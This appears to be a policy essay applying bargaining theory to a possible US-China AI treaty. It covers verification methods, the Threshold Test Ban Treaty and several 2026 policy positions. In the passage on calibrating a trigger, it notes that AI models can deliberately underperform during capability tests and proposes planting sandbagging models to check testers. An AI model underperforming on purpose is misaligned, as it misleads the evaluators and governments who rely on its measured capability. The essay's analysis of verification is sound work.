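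METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

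If a treaty set its trigger at double the earlier pace, that interval would leave the chance that the trigger had been met close to even. The result also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out. A state that declared only its released systems could therefore hide an acceleration without falsifying any scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

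Bot Mutiny reports that most of the evidence METR had found most informative was redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

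Two governments might accept a similar arrangement, with inspectors who see everything and report only a verdict. This would limit the exposure that worries Coe and Vaynman, but it would work only if each government believed the inspectors.

### When to believe a mediator

In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Kydd examines when a state should believe a mediator who reports on its opponent's resolve. Kydd shows that a neutral mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to tell each side that the other is determined to fight, whether or not this is true, because both will then make concessions. Neither side should therefore believe such a report. A warning that the opponent is strong is more credible from a mediator who favours the side receiving it and would have liked to give better news.

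The same reasoning applies to reports about capability. Suppose a mediator has inspected B's laboratories and is 95 percent sure that B is behind. If the mediator reports that B is behind, A demands 0.9, and there is a 5 percent chance that B is actually close and refuses. If the mediator reports that B is close, A demands 0.6 and there is no risk of a race. A mediator who wants only to prevent a race will therefore always report that B is close, and A will learn nothing from the report.

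A mediator who also cares about A's payoff may tell the truth. An honest report raises that payoff from 0.6 to 0.875 on average (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4), a gain of 0.275, but carries a 5 percent risk of a race. If the mediator values A's payoff as much as A does, it will report honestly unless its own additional loss from a race is more than 5.5. That is very high on this scale, but a country that feared a catastrophe for everyone might not find it absurd.

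B would have reason to distrust a report on A from A's friends. The two states could use a joint team of inspectors, some chosen by each side, so that each government hears the findings from people who share its interests. If both halves of the team agree, their verdict should carry more weight than a neutral report.

Inspectors also have their own interests. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which would give an evaluator a reason to be lenient. METR still found that Anthropic may have passed a threshold earlier than the company had publicly stated, and this finding is more believable because a reassuring one would have been easier to give.

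### What inspectors could check now

Research on verification is most advanced for computing power, which is physical and hard to hide in large amounts. A data centre with 100,000 advanced AI chips draws well over 100 megawatts, and satellite images can show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, whistleblowers, inspections and devices on the chips.

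Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would also keep enough records of each training run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights.

This approach is attractive because inspectors need only a small sample. If a state secretly uses 1 percent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 69 chips has a 50 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 138 has a 75 percent chance. These match the two detection rates in the earlier examples, provided the inspectors recognise what they find. The calculation fails if the state runs its hidden work on chips missing from the declared inventory.

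*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent verification approaches, which use security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and personnel, for example through whistleblower programmes. It concludes that states could eventually use these approaches to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI work, but that nobody has yet built or stress-tested most of the technology. Satellites, customs data and human sources are available today, but they are better at showing how much computing power a state has than what it does with it.

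None of these methods directly measures what share of research AI systems do. Negotiators could instead limit the computing power that goes into improving AI. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition of the work such a limit would cover. The definition errs towards counting harmless work as capabilities research rather than missing real capabilities research, and it excludes activities that use very little computing power. Inspectors can be stricter under such a rule because a false alarm uses up some of a laboratory's allowance, whereas in the talks between A and B it could start a race.

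### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could measure yields to the other's satisfaction. Each could detect the other's large explosions with seismometers thousands of miles away, but estimating the yield from the strength of the seismic signal was much harder because the relationship between the two depended on the rock.

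The hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, while the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries them well, so an explosion of the same size produced a signal about 0.35 magnitude units stronger in Kazakhstan. An analyst who used the Nevada formula to estimate the yield of a Soviet test would get almost three times the true figure.

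As a remedy, the treaty's protocol required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of past tests for calibration, but only once both had ratified. The United States delayed ratifying, partly because it doubted it could verify the limit, so it did not receive the data that would have eased that doubt. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

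False alarms were almost inevitable with this method. US officials described seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two. If this means that 95 percent of estimates fall within that factor, about one honest 120-kiloton test in four would appear to break the limit. The negotiators had foreseen some of this, and the two governments had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

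The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site, with a cable in a hole close to the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed reveals the yield. Officials put the error at about 30 percent, which would reduce false alarms for a 120-kiloton test to about one in twenty. But the cable could also pick up signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the two sides had to agree on equipment to screen them out.

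They tried the method together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. On August 17, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on September 14, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Because they now knew the yields, seismologists in both countries could also use the signals from the two explosions to correct their formulas. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

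Better measurement was only one reason for the change. Gorbachev was far more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to admit inspectors, and critics of the Reagan administration thought seismology had been good enough all along. But the experiment let each government take its own measurements on the other's territory, so neither had to rely on the other's word.

Two states could calibrate a trigger in a similar way before they sign anything. Each could bring an old model that no longer held valuable secrets, let the other side's testers examine it with their own methods, and then reveal its records of how much research the model had done. Comparing these records with the testers' estimates would show how far off each side tended to be. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a model can deliberately underperform during a test, so the states would also need to plant some models trained to do badly and see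 how many the testers caught.

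## Checking whether hidden information is what blocks the deal

Signals, menus and inspections supply missing information, so they can rescue a deal only if missing information is blocking it. A negotiator can check by imagining that each government could read every record in the other's laboratories. If the two would then sign, hidden information is the obstacle. If one would still refuse because the other would later gain by breaking the deal, the obstacle is a commitment problem. If the records wouldn't show how capable the systems are because the laboratories themselves don't know, the obstacle is shared ignorance.

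| Cause | What happens as the two sides learn more about each other | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Their estimates converge and a deal comes closer | Signals, menus of terms, verification |
| Commitment problem | They may become surer that no promise would hold | Halting the shift in power, early warning of a breach, penalties |
| Shared ignorance | They find little to exchange | Joint work on measurement, terms that adjust to later results |

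None of these remedies helps if a government values the early benefits of a race so highly that no terms would satisfy it.

### What learning does to the talks

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to more than 100 percent. Fearon attributes much of the gap to information only Japan had. Its intelligence service understood Russia's weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. Russia thought Japan would not dare to attack and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan could not correct the mistake, because Russia would not have believed an announcement, and revealing the war plan might have ruined the plan.

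In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in the 1930s as it learned more about Hitler's aims. In 1938 British officials were unsure whether he wanted more than Austria and the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that they could not satisfy him. A few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Standard models of hidden information cannot produce this result, Powell notes, because in them a fully informed state always prefers to make whatever concessions would satisfy its opponent rather than fight.

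Negotiators discussing a trigger could watch for the same difference. If a joint test or a leak brings both the two sides' estimates and their offers closer, hidden information was probably part of the problem. If the estimates converge but the offers harden, better inspection alone is unlikely to help.

How long a dispute lasts also helps show whether hidden information is blocking a deal. Powell cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually understands the other's capabilities and resolve quite well, so hidden information is a poor explanation for why the fighting continues. A long stalemate over AI would be weaker evidence against hidden information, because laboratories' capabilities change every few months and what A learned about B last year may be out of date.

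### A deal that fails with nothing hidden

Suppose B is close and both sides know it. B can secure 0.4 in every period by racing now, as in the running example. If B waits, A's lead will grow until B is behind, and A can then limit B to 0.1, which is all a race would then be worth to B. To persuade B to wait, A can offer it at most 1, the whole value, in the first period.

| Number of periods | B's total if it acts now | B's largest possible total if it waits |
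|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

With four or more periods ahead, B acts now, whatever A offers today. Both sides would prefer to split the benefits evenly in every period, which would give each 2.0 over four periods instead of the 1.6 they get from a race. A would gladly promise this, but B knows that A could demand 0.9 once it was stronger.

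Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position acts because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. The change in power creates the incentive to break the promise, so neither side needs to have bad motives or misjudge the other's.

B might do better than 0.1 if A agreed to share more of the gains from avoiding a race. Powell finds that a rising state can credibly promise everything except what it could later secure by fighting. In the example, A could later secure 0.7 by racing, so it can promise B up to 0.3 per period. With that share, B would wait unless there were eight or more periods ahead. B would also get 0.3 later if A kept making the demands but A's chance of winning rose by only 0.1, so slower shifts are less dangerous.

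Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the amount A can secure rises by 0.3 per period, from 0.4 to 0.7, and the surplus is 0.2. For patient states, the condition simplifies to whether what B can secure now plus what A can secure later exceeds the whole prize. If it does, no promise will hold. Here the sum is 1.1 (0.4 + 0.7). If each side lost 0.2 by racing instead of 0.1, the sum would be 0.9 (0.3 + 0.6), and A could credibly promise B more than B would get by acting.

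These same numbers made secrecy an obstacle earlier, because no single x suited both types of B. In this case, the obstacle is that no single x suits both B's position today and its position tomorrow. Talks can therefore fail over the same terms for either reason, and an outsider can't tell which from the terms alone.

### How a trigger could stop the shift

A trigger that stops both sides at once could solve B's problem by keeping A's chance of winning at 0.5. A deal at x = 0.5 would then suit both sides in every period. Although A is growing stronger, it has a reason to accept the limit, because otherwise B would act now. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the temptation to attack them.

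A trigger that binds each side separately can create the same problem in reverse. Suppose B is behind, so A could secure 0.7 by racing now. If A has to stop first and B catches up, B could later secure 0.4. The two figures again add up to 1.1, so A will refuse to sign.

Even a trigger that binds both parties at once works only if they can enforce it. The trigger replaces A's promise not to exploit its strength with a promise not to build that strength. A could still build in secret, but the new promise is easier to enforce because building takes time, and B can respond while B is still strong.

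The faster the shift, the less time B has to detect a breach and respond. Suppose A breaks the agreement, and its chance of winning rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 over a year. If B discovers the breach after m months and starts racing, A gets 0.4 + 0.025m in each later period, compared with 0.5 for keeping the agreement. A therefore gains by cheating if B takes more than four months to find out and respond, so an inspection system that was almost certain to catch a breach within a year would be too slow.

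B must also be willing to race once it has caught A. After four months A's chance of winning is 0.6, so B would get 0.3 from a race but 0.4 from a new deal that split the gains from avoiding a race evenly. If B renegotiates, A gets 0.6 and has profited from cheating. The treaty could make the response automatic, for example by immediately freeing B from its own limits and requiring other countries to cut off A's supply of chips.

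Better information helps here, even though the original problem was not one of information. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake discusses a model of the 2003 Iraq War by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro in which a state chooses whether to invest in new weapons. Lake, who had explained the war as a commitment problem, says this choice turns the commitment problem into one of asymmetric information. If one state could see the other's investments, it could threaten to act before they paid off, which might deter the other from making them. A negotiator who diagnoses a commitment problem should therefore still want verification, but should judge it by how early it gives warning.

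### Other promises that are hard to keep

Some concessions shift the balance of power. If A gives B chips, B can race harder later and demand more. Similarly, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland in 1939 to protect Leningrad, the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, the states never fight if each small concession shifts power only a little. Powell finds that a fight is certain only if a concession causes a fairly large jump in power. If fighting destroys 20 percent of the prize, the chance of winning has to jump by at least 0.25. Sending chips in small batches would therefore be safer than sending one shipment that let B train a much stronger model.

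An advantage in striking first can also block a deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the running example, the two sides lose a total of 0.2 by racing. If A's chance of winning is more than 0.2 higher when it sabotages B first than when B sabotages it first, no terms can make both sides prefer the deal to striking first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, argues that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

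Powell also counts indivisible issues as commitment problems. In the earlier case where B is close and the only workable packages are worth 0.35 and 0.65 to A, neither package suits both sides. A coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to each side, which is better than a race. But the loser of the toss is left with 0.35 and could get 0.4 by racing, so it has a reason to reject the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

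A government may also refuse a good deal because of its rivals at home. In Powell's model, the faction in power has to give the other faction a minimum share of the country's resources. Suppose that share is 20 percent, the country has a 50 percent chance of winning a race, and a race destroys 20 percent of the prize. The country as a whole should then accept any x above 0.4. But if the leader has an even chance of staying in power after signing a treaty and is certain to stay after winning a race, the leader will accept nothing below 0.64, while B will concede at most 0.6. The deal fails because the leader's domestic rivals cannot promise to compensate the leader if they take over. Inspecting laboratories would not reveal this problem and is not needed to fix it.

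### When there is nothing to reveal

A laboratory can disclose only what it knows. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that even the leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Developers can also be unsure how capable their systems are or how fast those systems are improving. Anthropic noticed one acceleration in its own development only afterwards, and METR could not determine exactly how large it was, even from inside the company.

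Two states can still agree on terms when neither knows whether B is behind or close. Suppose both think these possibilities are equally likely. Both then put A's chance of winning at 0.65, so both would accept any x between 0.55 and 0.75. B has no secret to lie about, so in this respect they are better off than if B alone knew the truth.

The treaty can break down once both sides learn how close B is. Suppose they sign at x = 0.65. If B turns out to be close, it gets 0.35 under the treaty but could get 0.4 by racing. If B turns out to be behind, A gets 0.65 under the treaty but could get 0.7 by racing. One side wants to leave in either case, so shared ignorance becomes a commitment problem. If racing costs were 0.2 each, both sides would still accept 0.65 whatever they learned.

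The states could instead agree to adjust the terms once they know more. For example, x could be 0.8 if a later test shows that B was behind and 0.5 if it shows that B was close. Each side expects the same average payoff as before, and neither has a reason to leave after the test. But B's laboratories will probably learn the answer before anyone else, and B would then have a reason to distort the test. The two sides should therefore agree on the test before either knows the answer.

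Ignorance also makes a trigger hard to operate. If a laboratory cannot tell whether AI does 45 or 55 percent of its research, it may honestly report months late that it has crossed the threshold, and the other side may take the delay for a lie. The treaty could allow for a margin of error, as the American and Soviet governments did with their limit on nuclear tests. Or it could base the trigger on something that laboratories measure more reliably, such as the computing power they use for research.

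A state that wants to hide its capability could also pretend not to know it. To test whether the ignorance is real, laboratories could seal their forecasts of a new model's capability before training it and open them afterwards with both sides' experts present. If a laboratory's forecasts miss by as much as outsiders' do, it probably had little to hide. The laboratory would need to submit forecasts it had used to make decisions, such as how many chips to buy, because it could easily write bad ones just for the test.

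### When experts disagree about the same evidence

Fearon's theory assumes that rational people with the same information reach the same estimate, so two governments that disagree must know different things. Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, calls this assumption "utterly implausible". Experts who study the same ample evidence routinely disagree about what will happen because they have different theories of how the world works.

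Kirshner traces the mistake to rational expectations, an economic theory that assumes everybody knows the correct model of the economy. As the economist Thomas Sargent put it, "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model." Kirshner thinks this assumption might suit some economic questions that involve *risk*, where people know the odds, just as they can work out that two dice will add up to five about 11 percent of the time. War involves *uncertainty*, where nobody knows the odds, so sensible leaders have to guess.

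Kirshner (2024) argues in *Classical Realism is not ‘Everything, Everywhere, All at Once’* that bad theories survive because wars are complicated, few in number and unlike one another, which makes it hard for leaders to learn from their mistakes. Leaders have even less experience to learn from with AI, since nobody has yet seen two states race to superintelligence.

Fearon anticipated part of the objection. He found it entirely plausible that analysts with the same facts could reach different conclusions because the problem was too complex for them. He classed this as bounded rationality and left it out because he wanted to explain how fully rational states could fight. But he suggested that bounded rationality might cause more disagreements about relative power than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, a leader who met unexpectedly tough bargaining should conclude that the opponent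 was stronger than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's resolve.

Smith and Stam (2006) defended a model in which two nations can go to war because they start with different beliefs about who would win. Fey and Ramsay had objected that it was unnecessary to drop the usual assumption that both sides start with the same beliefs. A modeller who can choose any starting beliefs for the two sides can explain almost any war, so such a model is useful only if evidence from outside it shows what those beliefs were.

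Krasner (2024), in *Do We Learn Anything from Kirshner?*, makes a related complaint about Kirshner's wider approach. He grants Kirshner's point that domestic politics may matter but says Kirshner does not explain how to understand it. Kirshner accepts that his approach cannot offer certainty but thinks false certainty is more dangerous.

A negotiator can test for the disagreement that worries Kirshner without settling what counts as rational. Both sides' analysts could study the same records of an old model and write down their estimates separately. If the estimates are still far apart, secrets are not the cause. A government could also run the exercise with its own analysts. If they disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the rival, the government should not assume that the rival is hiding something.

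Disagreement about the facts can make a fixed deal impossible even after full disclosure. Suppose both sides have seen all of B's records, but A's experts are 90 percent sure that B is behind and B's experts are 90 percent sure that B is close. A then demands at least 0.67, and B concedes at most 0.63. More inspection won't help, but the adjustable terms from the case of shared ignorance will. Suppose the treaty sets x at 0.8 if a later test shows that B was behind, and at 0.5 if it shows that B was close. A then expects 0.77 and B expects 0.47, which is 0.10 more than each expects from a race. Both sides accept these terms because they expect the test to go their way, so the treaty must still bind the side that turns out to be wrong.

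### When companies know more than their governments

The theory treats each state as a single player that knows its own type. But companies hold most of the knowledge about what AI systems can do, and a government may know little more about its own country's laboratories than its rival does.

The American government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 illustrate the gap. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic announced on April 7 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. It set up an access programme for selected organisations, which eventually included 150 in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to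 both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable but still limits Mythos 5 to approved American users.

For about two months, a company largely decided who could use a capability that mattered to other states. The government moved quickly when it stepped in, which shows that it had the power to control the models. It is less clear whether it knew as much about them as Anthropic did, and a foreign negotiator would need to know both.

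Beijing may be better informed about some of its companies. Sheehan describes a Chinese system that requires models to be registered and tested, with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. But the early rules were mainly about controlling information online, so officials may still know little about how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, even if they know what its chatbot will say about politics.

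This gap can make an honest government appear dishonest. Suppose B's government sincerely believes that its laboratories are behind and signs at x = 0.8, which leaves it 0.2. A company then tells it that the laboratories were close all along, so a race would be worth 0.4 to B. B's government now wants to leave the deal, and A will probably conclude that it lied when it signed. Companies may also have reasons to mislead the government, such as overstating their progress to win subsidies or understating it to avoid regulation.

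Information can also get lost at each step. If a laboratory tells its government the truth 80 percent of the time, and the government passes on that report accurately 80 percent of the time, the full truth reaches the rival only 64 percent of the time. Inspecting the government more closely would improve only the second figure. Each state could first require its own laboratories to report their capabilities, with penalties for false reports, and then bring people from the laboratories to the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander report that at the 2024 Geneva meeting, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

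### Reading the statements of 2026

After the May summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Each government has a reason to do this whatever the other does, so the plan requires little bargaining. At most, it implies that neither government knows which methods work. The later agreement on a safety channel also sets no limit that either side would gain by breaking.

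Someone who says that China would never pause its AI development may believe that China prefers a race to any terms, may believe that it would sign and then cheat, or may be guessing about intentions that China has hidden. In the first case, there is nothing to negotiate. In the second, a deal would need enforcement, and in the third, negotiators would need a way to find out what China intends.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, clearly mean the second. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down, and that verification is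 almost impossible. Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the verification claim, according to a note in the article.

Their first argument describes a commitment problem in which only one side's promises are credible. China's detailed AI regulations suggest that Beijing can bind its companies when it wants to, but not that it would want to under a treaty. Their second argument is partly about the terms of the deal. If A is ahead, a trigger that stops both sides at once preserves A's lead, and A can ask for further concessions. This argument is stronger against a trigger that binds each side separately.

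R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes signing anything, citing two treaties as warnings. Japan openly left the Washington naval treaty system in 1934, after its rivals had spent years building their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street attributes both failures to how hard it is to verify compliance and how little a state loses by defecting.

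The two cases need different remedies. Better verification might have exposed the Soviet programme. Japan's rivals knew without inspections that it was leaving the Washington treaty, but they needed a way to respond before they fell behind. The treaty required two years' notice, which gave them some time to prepare. With AI, a breach might matter for less than two years, so a treaty would need a way to restore the other side's position almost at once.

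Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the countries exchange some methods. The case for this rests mainly on their shared ignorance. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. He also sees an information problem, since leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume the worst. Talks can show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, though they cannot prove that it will act.

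The technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would put off red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither president made his country's restraint conditional on the other's. This approach works for precautions that each state would take on its own, but a capability trigger requires a state to give up something it would otherwise keep.

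Both proposals keep export controls out of the talks. If ignorance is the main obstacle, this prevents a dispute about chips from disrupting a useful exchange. But if the obstacle is the terms of a bargain, it removes one of the easiest ways to adjust them. MacCarthy and Schonander want the separation because they expect China to see any pressure over its open-source models as a backdoor attempt to hold back its AI industry. The exchange could test whether this suspicion of American motives is part of the obstacle. If China shares its testing methods once competition is off the agenda, suspicion was probably part of the obstacle.

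| Position | Main cause it implies | Evidence that would support this diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg: no arms control | Commitment problem | China refuses automatic penalties for a breach, even with terms it likes |
| R Street: talk but sign nothing | Commitment problem, made worse by hidden information | American opposition persists after a successful trial of verification |
| Sheehan: safety in parallel | Shared ignorance, with some hidden information | Both countries' laboratories misjudge their own models, and their estimates improve when they share methods |
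| MacCarthy and Schonander: technical exchange first | Shared ignorance and suspicion of motives | Cooperation improves when trade and chips are off the agenda |

None of this evidence would be conclusive. China might refuse penalties because it expected the United States to falsely accuse it of a breach, and American opposition might persist because of domestic politics. Each test is more informative if the governments say beforehand what result would change their minds.

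The order in which the two governments tackle the problems also matters. A technical exchange that taught them both to measure capability would reduce their shared ignorance, but might also show them which side was ahead. In the running example, they could have agreed on x = 0.65 while neither knew whether B was behind or close, but not once they knew. If they begin with measurement, as Sheehan and MacCarthy and Schonander in effect recommend, they should settle early how the results will affect the terms of any later treaty.
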